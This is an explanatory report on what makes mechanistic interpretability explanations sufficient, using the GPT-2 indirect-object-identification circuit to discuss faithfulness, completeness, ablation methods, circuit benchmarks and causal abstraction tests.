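# Standards for explanatory sufficiency in mechanistic interpretability

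## Model behaviours, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural study, which records only which outputs follow which inputs. A typical finding names a few parts of a network and describes what each contributes. For example, a language model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" continues with "Mary". A researcher might attribute this to certain attention heads, small units that carry information from one word to another. This report is about what must be true for such an explanation to be sufficient.

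Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), which reviews philosophical accounts of explanation for AI researchers, holds that different types of explanation suit different goals. The researcher with the attention heads is offering a mechanistic explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say that this type of explanation identifies a set of parts and activities and shows how their organisation produces the phenomenon.

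### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. The vector initially encodes the token and its place in the sequence. It then passes through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each component reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. Its final value, apart from a rescaling step, is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, so researchers can examine what each component added.

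Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head forms a query vector at one position, compares it with key vectors at that position and earlier ones, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to combine information from those positions. The positions a head attends to and what it writes as a result therefore describe much of what it does. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

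Finally, the model converts the last position's vector into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. In the example, the useful quantity is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of zero means the two names are equally probable, and a difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

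Explanations also refer to features, which are properties that a model represents internally, usually as directions in the space of its activations (the values its components produce on a given input). Single neurons seldom correspond to single features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions instead, often with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predicts the presence of a concept and that changing the feature changes the behaviour connected with that concept. Williams and colleagues warn that some papers use "feature" for the internal state and others for the thing in the world that the state represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A claim about a feature can be wrong because the model does not use the direction at all, or because it uses the direction for something other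 than what the label suggests.

### Circuits and ablation

A model can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another. A circuit is a subgraph that someone proposes as the mechanism of a behaviour. Its nodes can be attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or features. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "circuit" operationally, to mean a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial part of the model's performance on a task. What counts as a circuit therefore depends on how the researcher draws the graph, selects the edges and measures recovery.

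Researchers cannot run a few attention heads outside the transformer, so they leave them in place and ablate the other components, replacing those components' activity with values that carry no information about the input being tested. The simplest replacement value is zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy and gave a likely reason: later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant, so setting that output to zero is itself a disturbance. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's activity with its average over a reference set of sentences. Averaging removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays the same, so the choice of set matters. In the Mary and John sentences, one name always occurs twice, and an average over them would still carry that fact. Wang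 and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same template but three different names.

Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value on a single other input. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes how this works for edges. If the edge from component X to component Y lies outside the circuit, Y receives X's output from the other input, while components that X reaches through the circuit still receive its real output. Makou and colleagues note that switching between zero, mean and resample ablation can change which circuit a search recovers for the same model and task.

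### The circuit that writes "Mary"

The example comes from Wang and colleagues, who called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated sentences from 15 templates, using both orders of the two names, and drew the names, places and objects at random. The correct completion is the name that has occurred only once. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Over 100,000 sentences, the model's average logit difference was 3.56, and it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

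A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output the other. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 heads carry out something like it. They worked backwards from the logits with a method they called path patching, which replaces what one head sends along one route with what it would have sent on a three-name sentence, and measures how far the logit difference moves. The account is easier to follow forwards. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.)

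Duplicate token heads (0.1, 3.0 and, less sharply, 0.10) attend from the second "John" to the first and output the first one's position. Four induction heads output the same information less directly, relying on two previous token heads that have already copied the first "John" to the token after it.

S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), where S stands for the subject, "John", act at the end of the sentence. They read from the second "John" and reduce later heads' attention to that name. Wang and colleagues found two signals in their output, one carrying the name and the other its position, and tested them by patching in output from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31P + 0.99T, so position had the larger effect. Here P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and T takes the same values for the name signal, or 0 for an unrelated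 name. With both signals inverted, the difference fell to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the end of the sentence to the names and copy what they attend to. Because of the S-inhibition heads, most of their attention goes to "Mary" (0.59 on average). To check the copying, Wang and colleagues applied each head's weights directly to name tokens. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

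Negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names as name mover heads do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident and so limits the penalty for confident mistakes in training.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads, the logit difference surprisingly dropped by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over their function. The researchers added the eight most influential backup heads to the circuit. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names, and two attend to "John".

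Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they never ablated the MLPs when testing the circuit, which leaves a large gap in their account. Knocking out any single MLP after the first does little harm, but knocking out all of these later MLPs together brings the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit they tested was therefore the 26 heads together with the model's intact MLPs.

This is an early result on a model that was tiny even for its time, but it remains useful because so many researchers have since tested it. It is also famous enough that language models can describe it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main head groups but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research.

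### One output, a pattern, a capacity

The question "Why did the model write 'Mary'?" may be about a single output, the word that followed one particular sentence. It may also be about a pattern, the model's preference for the unrepeated name across sentences of a certain kind, or about a capacity, the model's ability to identify indirect objects at all. Wang and colleagues' circuit is mainly an answer about the pattern, which their templates and measure define.

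Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, define a task by its distribution of prompts, its rule for the correct answer and its measure of success. Changing only the measure of success is enough to change the behaviour. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small at roughly 80% accuracy on IOI, far below Wang and colleagues' 99.3%. The gap probably comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues' figure measures only how often the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". On their sentences, the model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, so a third word could have ranked first in many cases.

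An explanation of a model's general behaviour on a task can fail to explain its output on a particular prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect object identification (IOI) sentence by identifying the incoming signals each head needed to attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits clustered by the order of the names, and heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. A circuit averaged over both orders may therefore combine two distinct mechanisms. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the IOI circuit differed most from the full model on sentences about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, and they suspect that heads outside the circuit become active on those sentences.

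Explaining single outputs is also harder in practice. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) limited each circuit to 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. A circuit for the whole IOI dataset recovered about 65% of the model's overall performance, whereas circuits built for one sentence at a time recovered less than 50% on average. They attribute the gap to the search method, which picks up noise that averaging over many sentences would cancel, and scores edges individually although they work in combination. For one sentence on which the method failed, circuits built from paraphrases of it recovered the model's performance. The low figure is therefore only weak evidence that single outputs lack compact explanations.

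Researchers are most tempted to generalise from a model's behaviour on one pattern of text to a general capacity. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a task such as addition is a human concept which only a dataset makes concrete, and that the usual methods implicitly assume a single mechanism implements it. Wang and colleagues report a counterexample to generalising from their own results. When they inserted a short sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23 and the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time. An extra mention of John did not cause a comparable drop. A reader who can identify indirect objects does not lose track of the recipient because her name appears twice, so the circuit explains something narrower than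 the name of the task suggests. The circuit also does not fully explain the failure, because on these sentences the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover.

### Sufficient to cause and sufficient to explain

A circuit is causally sufficient for a behaviour if it produces the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. The IOI circuit comes fairly close, keeping 87% of the average logit difference. An explanation, by contrast, is sufficient if it does everything that its explanandum and purpose require. The complete model is causally sufficient for everything it does, but citing the complete model does not explain why it wrote "Mary".

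Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, in five models larger than GPT-2 small. When the circuits consisted of heads and whole MLPs, much the same components recurred across examples of a task, and for most tasks removing them hurt performance more than removing a random set of the same size and make-up. But removing another task's circuit hurt nearly as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one discovery method and 5.4 under the other. Components that the model needs just as much for addition cannot explain why it chose "Mary" over "John". Circuits of single neurons were specific to their tasks but varied widely between examples. At the median, the neurons shared by at least half the examples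 made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

These were automatically extracted circuits in other models, so the result does not count directly against the 26 heads. It does show that the explanation Wang and colleagues give depends on the roles they assign to the heads, since a bare list of head numbers could pass an ablation test. In their account, the model chooses "Mary" because some heads detect a repetition, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the name that is left. How much more the account should explain depends on its use. Williams and colleagues argue that no single way of dividing up a network is correct for every purpose, and that controlling outputs, understanding generalisation and detecting deception may each require a different division.

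"Mary" is the correct word because John is giving the drink, so it goes to the other person. This doesn't explain how a model that works by spotting repeated names produces "Mary". The two explanations are easy to confuse when the model answers correctly, because both lead to the same word. Zhang and colleagues separated them by examining the model's mistakes and scoring each circuit against the model's output instead of the true answer. With mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit matched the model on 99.5% of the sentences it got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On most of the other errors, the circuit gave the correct name, which fits the sentence but not the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues then restored some of the heads that Wang and colleagues had left out, at particular positions. In a fresh test set, this raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while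 agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points.

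## How well a circuit reproduces a behaviour

Checking whether a circuit repeats the model's mistakes is a recent idea. Wang and colleagues instead tested their circuit of 26 attention heads for what they called faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Much of the later work on evaluating circuits refines or disputes these tests.

### Three criteria for the IOI circuit

Let m(C) be the average logit difference over the test sentences when a circuit C runs with the other attention heads ablated, and let m(M) be the average for the full model. A circuit is faithful if the gap |m(M) − m(C)| is small. For the IOI circuit, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56. Faithfulness rules out a circuit that lacks something the behaviour requires, but it is otherwise a weak criterion, because a circuit can be faithful with half the mechanism missing.

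Wang and colleagues illustrate the missing half with an imaginary model in which two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, run side by side and an OR operation combines their results. C₁ alone does the task as well as the model does, so it is faithful, but an explanation that names only C₁ leaves out something the model uses. The completeness criterion catches this. It requires that, for every subset K of the circuit, the following gap is small:

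|m(C ∖ K) − m(M ∖ K)|

Here "∖ K" means that the researcher has ablated K as well. Ablating K should have the same effect on the circuit and on the model. If K is the whole of C₁, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works through C₂, so the gap is large and C₁ fails.

Wang and colleagues had to sample, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole groups of heads (such as all the name movers) gave only small gaps. A greedy search, which builds a subset one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, then found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, close to the model's entire logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The definition requires a small gap for every subset, so strictly speaking the IOI circuit is incomplete.

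Minimality rules out passengers. For every component v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other components for which this difference is large:

|m(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − m(C ∖ K)|

Researchers can choose K because parts of a circuit may be redundant. In the imaginary model, removing part of C₁ from the combined circuit changes nothing while C₂ still works, but destroys the behaviour once C₂ is gone. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference, although the researchers had to pick K carefully for some heads. An effect of 1% is small, and a component passes if it matters in just one damaged version of the circuit.

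Faithfulness and completeness can favour different circuits. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers and with fewer induction and duplicate token heads. Its gap from the full model's performance was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Knocking out random subsets or whole groups of heads easily showed that it was incomplete, though both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. Which circuit explains more depends on what is being explained. Backup name movers do not normally copy the name to the output, but completeness requires them because they do so when the regular name movers are knocked out. An explanation of why the model wrote "Mary" can leave them out, but an explanation of the model's capacity for the task probably can't.

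### Faithfulness as a single number

A gap of 0.46 is hard to compare with gaps on other tasks, so researchers often normalise it:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. F is 0 when a circuit's average equals the empty circuit's and 1 when it equals the full model's. With averages of 3.1 for the circuit, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 3.5 for the model, F is 2.9/3.3, or about 0.88. If the empty circuit's average were 2.0, F would fall to 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73, because most of the preference for the right answer would be present without the circuit. F exceeds 1 when the circuit's average preference for the right answer is stronger than the model's.

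Even an F of exactly 1 does not mean that the circuit and the model give the same answers. Suppose the model's margins (the logit of the right answer minus the logit of its rival) on two prompts are 4 and −1, so it answers the first correctly and the second incorrectly. The circuit's margin is 1.5 on both prompts, and the empty circuit's is 0. The model and the circuit both average 1.5, so F is 1. But the circuit answers the second prompt correctly, which the model does not. Its margin is 2.5 below the model's on the first prompt and 2.5 above it on the second, and these differences cancel in the average.

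The problem is worse when the model rarely makes errors. The held-out IOI set that Zhang and colleagues used contained 225 model errors in 26,000 prompts, so a circuit could disagree with the model on all 225 and barely change the average.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the IOI circuit on individual prompts. The percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovered had an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, presumably where the model's own logit difference was close to zero. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave substantially higher scores than Wang and colleagues' method of dividing one average by another. In the two-prompt example, the same change instead lowers the circuit's score from 100%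 to −56%, the average of 37.5% and −150%.

Miller and colleagues want researchers to report the worst case as well as the average, and they think a good circuit's score should vary little from prompt to prompt. That seems right whenever the thing to be explained is a pattern of outputs, because a circuit that is right only on average has not reproduced the pattern.

### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

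Faithfulness is a test of causal sufficiency because the researcher keeps the circuit and ablates the rest of the model. A test of necessity ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. The results can differ because components combine in different ways, as patching experiments show. In noising, a researcher runs the model on the original prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, a similar sentence with a different answer. If the original answer disappears, the component was necessary. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and restores one component's original activation. If the original answer returns, that component was sufficient when everything else was at its corrupted value.

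*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) works through a hypothetical circuit in which a component C depends on two others, A and B:

| How C depends on A and B | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both (AND) | The answer disappears | The answer stays away |
| C needs either (OR) | The answer survives | The answer returns |

The results for B are the same. A researcher who only denoises will miss both inputs of an AND gate, and one who only noises will miss both inputs of an OR gate.

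Automated searches often change components one at a time and leave each change in place, which leads to a different mistake. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a denoising search through an AND gate with inputs A and B. Restoring A has no effect, so the search discards A but leaves it restored. Restoring B then completes the pair and the answer returns, so the search keeps B. A search that begins with B keeps A instead. By the same reasoning, a noising search through an OR gate keeps only the input it tries last. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, like C₁ in the imaginary model.

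The name movers look like an OR gate, because the model performs almost as well when all three are ablated. However, in a true OR gate both inputs are active all along, whereas the backup heads mostly take up the copying after the ablation. Similarly, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This is usually called self-repair, as in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). Wang and colleagues had guessed that their backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, though dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

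Because of self-repair, a small effect can mean either that the ablated component was doing little or that it was doing a lot and something else took over. Late MLP layers may add to the difficulty. McGrath and colleagues found that these layers lower the score of the most likely token. If they lower it less when that token's lead shrinks, the ablation's effect will look smaller than it should. In all these cases the ablated model runs a computation that the intact model does not, which is a problem because ablation is meant to show what the intact model does.

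### How the choice of ablation changes the score

A researcher who ablates part of a transformer has to decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what values to substitute, which token positions to change, whether to destroy the original signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Miller and colleagues listed these choices for seven earlier studies and found that no two studies had made all of them the same way.

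They then varied the choices for the IOI circuit. Cutting connections instead of components raised the score substantially. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every word position than when they spared the positions where the circuit places each head. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. If Wang and colleagues had seen that figure instead of 87%, they might have ended up with a different circuit.

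This sensitivity persists. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues measured an F of 0.956 for the same circuit under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation. The direction of a shift is also hard to predict. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, inflated a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, whereas the finer test had given the higher score for the IOI circuit.

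Miller and colleagues argue that the best circuit for a set of prompts is not defined until the researcher also chooses an ablation method. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer that was compiled from a written program instead of trained. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries positional information, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation preserves this information, so the circuit can omit the connection, but zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit must include the connection. Three automated methods had seemed to fail on this model because researchers had compared their output with the circuit that zero ablation requires. All three succeeded perfectly when compared with the circuit that resample ablation requires, with two of the methods adapted to score connections.

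The choice of ablation therefore helps determine what a circuit can explain. Mean ablation over sentences with three names preserves the fact that a name comes next, so the resulting circuit can at most explain why the model chose "Mary" over another name. Miller and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants to know why the model produced a name at all should use zero ablation. But the IOI circuit's score also rose steadily with the number of sentences averaged to produce the replacement values, which is harder to justify because that number doesn't seem to correspond to any question about GPT-2.

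### Comparing circuits with chance

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced "small" and "large" with statistical tests. They applied three strict tests to six published circuits, four from trained transformers and two from compiled transformers.

The equivalence test requires the circuit's probability of outperforming the full model on a random prompt to be between 0.4 and 0.6. The independence test removes the circuit and requires the performance of what remains to be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance. The minimality test checks whether the circuit contains superfluous connections. Because nobody knows in advance which connections are superfluous, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit for comparison. They then tested whether removing each original connection did more harm than removing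 an added one usually does.

Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. Two other circuits come from very small transformers. The one that continues repeated text passed independence and minimality, and the one that completes Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit passed none of the tests, and neither did the other GPT-2 circuit, which picks a later year to complete phrases such as "the war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the later-year circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness.

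The minimality result seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that every head mattered. This is partly because Shi and colleagues test connections rather than heads, but the two definitions of minimality also treat redundancy in opposite ways. In the earlier imaginary model, where C₁ and C₂ are joined by an OR, a complete circuit has to include both. Wang and colleagues' definition counts that circuit as minimal because each part matters once the other is gone. Shi and colleagues remove one connection at a time from the otherwise intact circuit, so every connection in C₁ looks superfluous while C₂ still works, and vice versa. For a model with this kind of redundancy, a circuit that is complete by Wang and colleagues' definition cannot be minimal by Shi and colleagues' definition.

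Equivalence is also a weaker standard than its name suggests. The circuit in the two-prompt example does better than the model on one prompt and worse on the other, so it would pass over many such prompts. Passing means only that the test found no significant difference, and Shi and colleagues say they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

Shi and colleagues also ran less strict comparisons with random circuits, scoring faithfulness on each prompt separately so that errors on different prompts could not cancel out. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. As expected, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size, but under resample ablation it also did more damage than removing the entire model. They conclude that the damage from removing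 a circuit is not enough to judge it by. Overall, their results rule out both that the published circuits are arbitrary subnetworks and that the larger ones contain all and only the components responsible for the behaviour.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The most widely shared standard is now the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. It scores circuit-finding methods rather than individual circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A method ranks the parts of a model by importance. The benchmark then uses the ranking to build circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and computes F for each size on held-out prompts. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and the models range from GPT-2 small to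 the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

MIB summarises the resulting curve in two ways, where k is the size of the circuit as a fraction of the model:

CPR = ∫ F(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − F(Cₖ)| dk

A good circuit has a high circuit performance ratio (CPR) and a low circuit–model distance (CMD), where a CMD of 0 is perfect. If F were 1.5 over half the range of circuit sizes and 0.5 over the other half, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0.5. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find the parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm behind the model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is desirable.

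CMD is clearly better than CPR for judging explanations. The highest CPR in the 2025 results for Google's Gemma 2 on IOI was 3.20, so those circuits favoured the right answer about three times as strongly as the model did. They may be useful for improving performance, but they do not reproduce what the model does. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports the same problem in a comparison of two newer methods on twelve combinations of model and task. One method had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits favoured the right answer more strongly than the model did. Its 1 − CMD scores totalled 1.0 out of a possible 12, compared with 9.1 for the other method.

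*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods that work well. A method that correctly finds components which lower the score of the right answer will rank them as important and include them in its small circuits, which lowers F. The objection has some merit if the aim is to rank components, but the penalty is fair if the aim is to find a circuit that behaves like the model, because a small circuit dominated by such components does not. A separate flaw in CMD is that it is built on averages, so the circuit in the two-prompt example, which has an F of 1, would add nothing to the distance.

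Three teams entered eight methods in the 2025 shared task. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. On IOI, the best CMD scores were between 0.01 and 0.03, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits, so little room for improvement remains. On the harder of the two sets of science questions, the best score for Llama 3.1 was 0.18. The leaderboard stayed open, and researchers still use the benchmark to compare methods. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to compare methods on Llama 3.1.

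### Consistency and specificity

None of these scores shows whether a circuit is specific to its task, so Li and Subramani also tested circuits for consistency and specificity.

Li and Subramani's six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about colours in the prompt, and easy and hard school science questions. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit, S, was the set of nodes in at least half of the example circuits. They computed the scores with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effect of patching each node for all nodes at once instead of patching them one by one.

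Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that lies in S. When the nodes were attention heads and whole MLPs, median reuse was 88.6% under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. With a stricter threshold, where S includes only nodes that appear in every example, average reuse under EAP-IG drops to 38.5%. For single MLP neurons, the median of about 4% is very low but above chance. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of the examples, and reuse would be zero.

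Li and Subramani compared circuits of heads and MLPs with random sets of nodes. The circuits were clearly necessary for every task except Boolean logic, where many of the same nodes recurred across examples but removing them made little difference. High reuse across examples therefore doesn't guarantee that a set of nodes matters much.

The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed, on average. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the gap was only 0.7 points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under RelP, compared with 29.4 and 26.8 points for circuits of neurons. The exception was IOI, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This fits Wang and colleagues' account fairly well, because they attribute the behaviour to attention heads and the neuron circuits contained only MLP neurons.

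The coarse circuits lack specificity because they overlap heavily across tasks. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks shared, on average, 56% of the nodes that appeared in either one. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Much of the overlap consists of whole MLPs, which made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models. In one Llama model, 17 nodes appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token.

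One interpretation is that these shared parts are enabling conditions, which a mechanism needs in order to have its effect but which aren't part of it. A computer's power supply, for example, is necessary for both its spreadsheet and its web browser but doesn't explain how either works. Another interpretation is that a whole MLP is too coarse a unit, and the two tasks use different neurons in the same block. The neuron results support this but don't rule out the first interpretation. Li and Subramani mention a third possibility, that models reuse general operations and that this helps them to generalise. On that view, sharing is a finding about the model instead of a defect in the circuit. Even so, a shared component is poor evidence that two tasks share an algorithm, because the overlap also appears between addition and science questions.

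Components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's were mostly no more specific than the rest. The exception was addition, where removing such components eliminated 95% of the accuracy, compared with 25% on the other tasks. In Gemma 2, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

How serious a problem this is for circuits depends on how reliable the example-level circuits are. Some of the variety among neurons may be noise from scoring a single prompt, a problem Wu and Barez also encountered on IOI. If so, the model's mechanism is more uniform than the 4% figure suggests. The coarse circuits' lack of specificity is harder to dismiss, because it appeared under two attribution methods and the conclusions held when Li and Subramani switched from zero to mean ablation.

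### A circuit that passes every test

A circuit explains only what the researcher allowed to vary. This would be true even of a circuit that matched the model on every prompt and under every further ablation, contained nothing superfluous, and recurred in all examples of its task and in no other task. For example, every score for the 26 IOI heads comes from a model whose MLPs are intact, so the scores don't show how much the task depends on the MLPs. Nor do they show how much it depends on information that the replacement values preserve, such as the fact that a name comes next.

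The circuit would also still show only where the computation happens. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks, including MIB, test whether a method finds the right components, while working out what those components do is still largely left to people. Shi and colleagues tested two compiled circuits, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes a proportion. Both passed all three strict tests, so the results do not show which circuit does what. Researchers know this from the programs the circuits were compiled from.

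## Whether the described algorithm is the one the model runs

An explanation of a network usually covers what the network computes as well as where. If Wang and colleagues are right about what the attention heads they studied do, the steps in their description should correspond to internal states of the model, in the same order and with the same effects on later steps. Matching outputs are not enough to show this, because different algorithms can give the same answers. Adding 1, 2 and 3 from left to right gives an intermediate sum of 3, while adding them from right to left gives 5, though the total is 6 either way.

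### Swapping an intermediate sum

Causal abstraction is the best-developed test of whether a model runs the described algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates it with a network that takes three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. The researcher first writes down a high-level algorithm as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. Here the algorithm computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. The researcher then proposes an alignment, which assigns each variable to a location in the network. For example, the alignment might assign S to a group of neurons called L.

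An interchange intervention tests the alignment. The researcher runs the network on one input but replaces L's activations with those from a second input, makes the same swap for S in the algorithm, and compares the two outputs. If the first input is (1, 2, 3) and the second is (4, 5, 6), S changes from 3 to 9, so the algorithm's output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, its later layers have used L as the algorithm uses S.

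A 12 from this one pair proves little, though. Each digit of the second input is 3 more than its counterpart in the first, so a location that held the sum of any two digits would also give 12. Replacing the second input with (4, 5, 9) separates the cases:

| What L holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
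| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| The finished total | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require agreement for every pair of inputs, which means a million swaps when the input is three digits. They also require a similar test for the location that holds z. The last row of the table shows the advantage of swapping over a probe, a classifier trained to read a variable off a network's activations. A probe can succeed by using information that the rest of the network ignores.

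Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy if both inputs are always the same, since such a swap changes nothing, but it is more demanding when the inputs differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with two true-or-false inputs that answers all four possible cases correctly but has an IIA of only 81.25%. Testing each of the algorithm's two intermediate variables on all 16 ordered pairs of inputs takes 32 swaps, and 6 of them give the wrong output.

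Geiger and colleagues studied two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The one based on BERT, a pretrained transformer, scored 88% on a hard version of the task, and its computation partly matched the tree-shaped algorithm that had generated the correct answers. The other, a recurrent network, scored 46% and showed no such structure.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this with distributed alignment search, a method that rotates the activations, swaps some of the new coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. The rotation is an example of an alignment map, a reversible function that re-describes the activations so that each variable has its own coordinates. The method learns the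 map by training it to make the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's, so a high IIA may reflect the map as well as the network.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes a rival test, in which a hypothesis determines which activations a researcher can replace without changing the behaviour. Suppose again that L holds x + y. When the network runs on (1, 2, 3), the researcher should be able to overwrite L with its activations on any input whose first two digits add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8), and still get 6. If L held the finished total, the output would be 11. Causal scrubbing keeps the variable's value the same, so the hypothesis predicts no change in output, whereas an interchange intervention usually changes the value to test whether the output changes as predicted.

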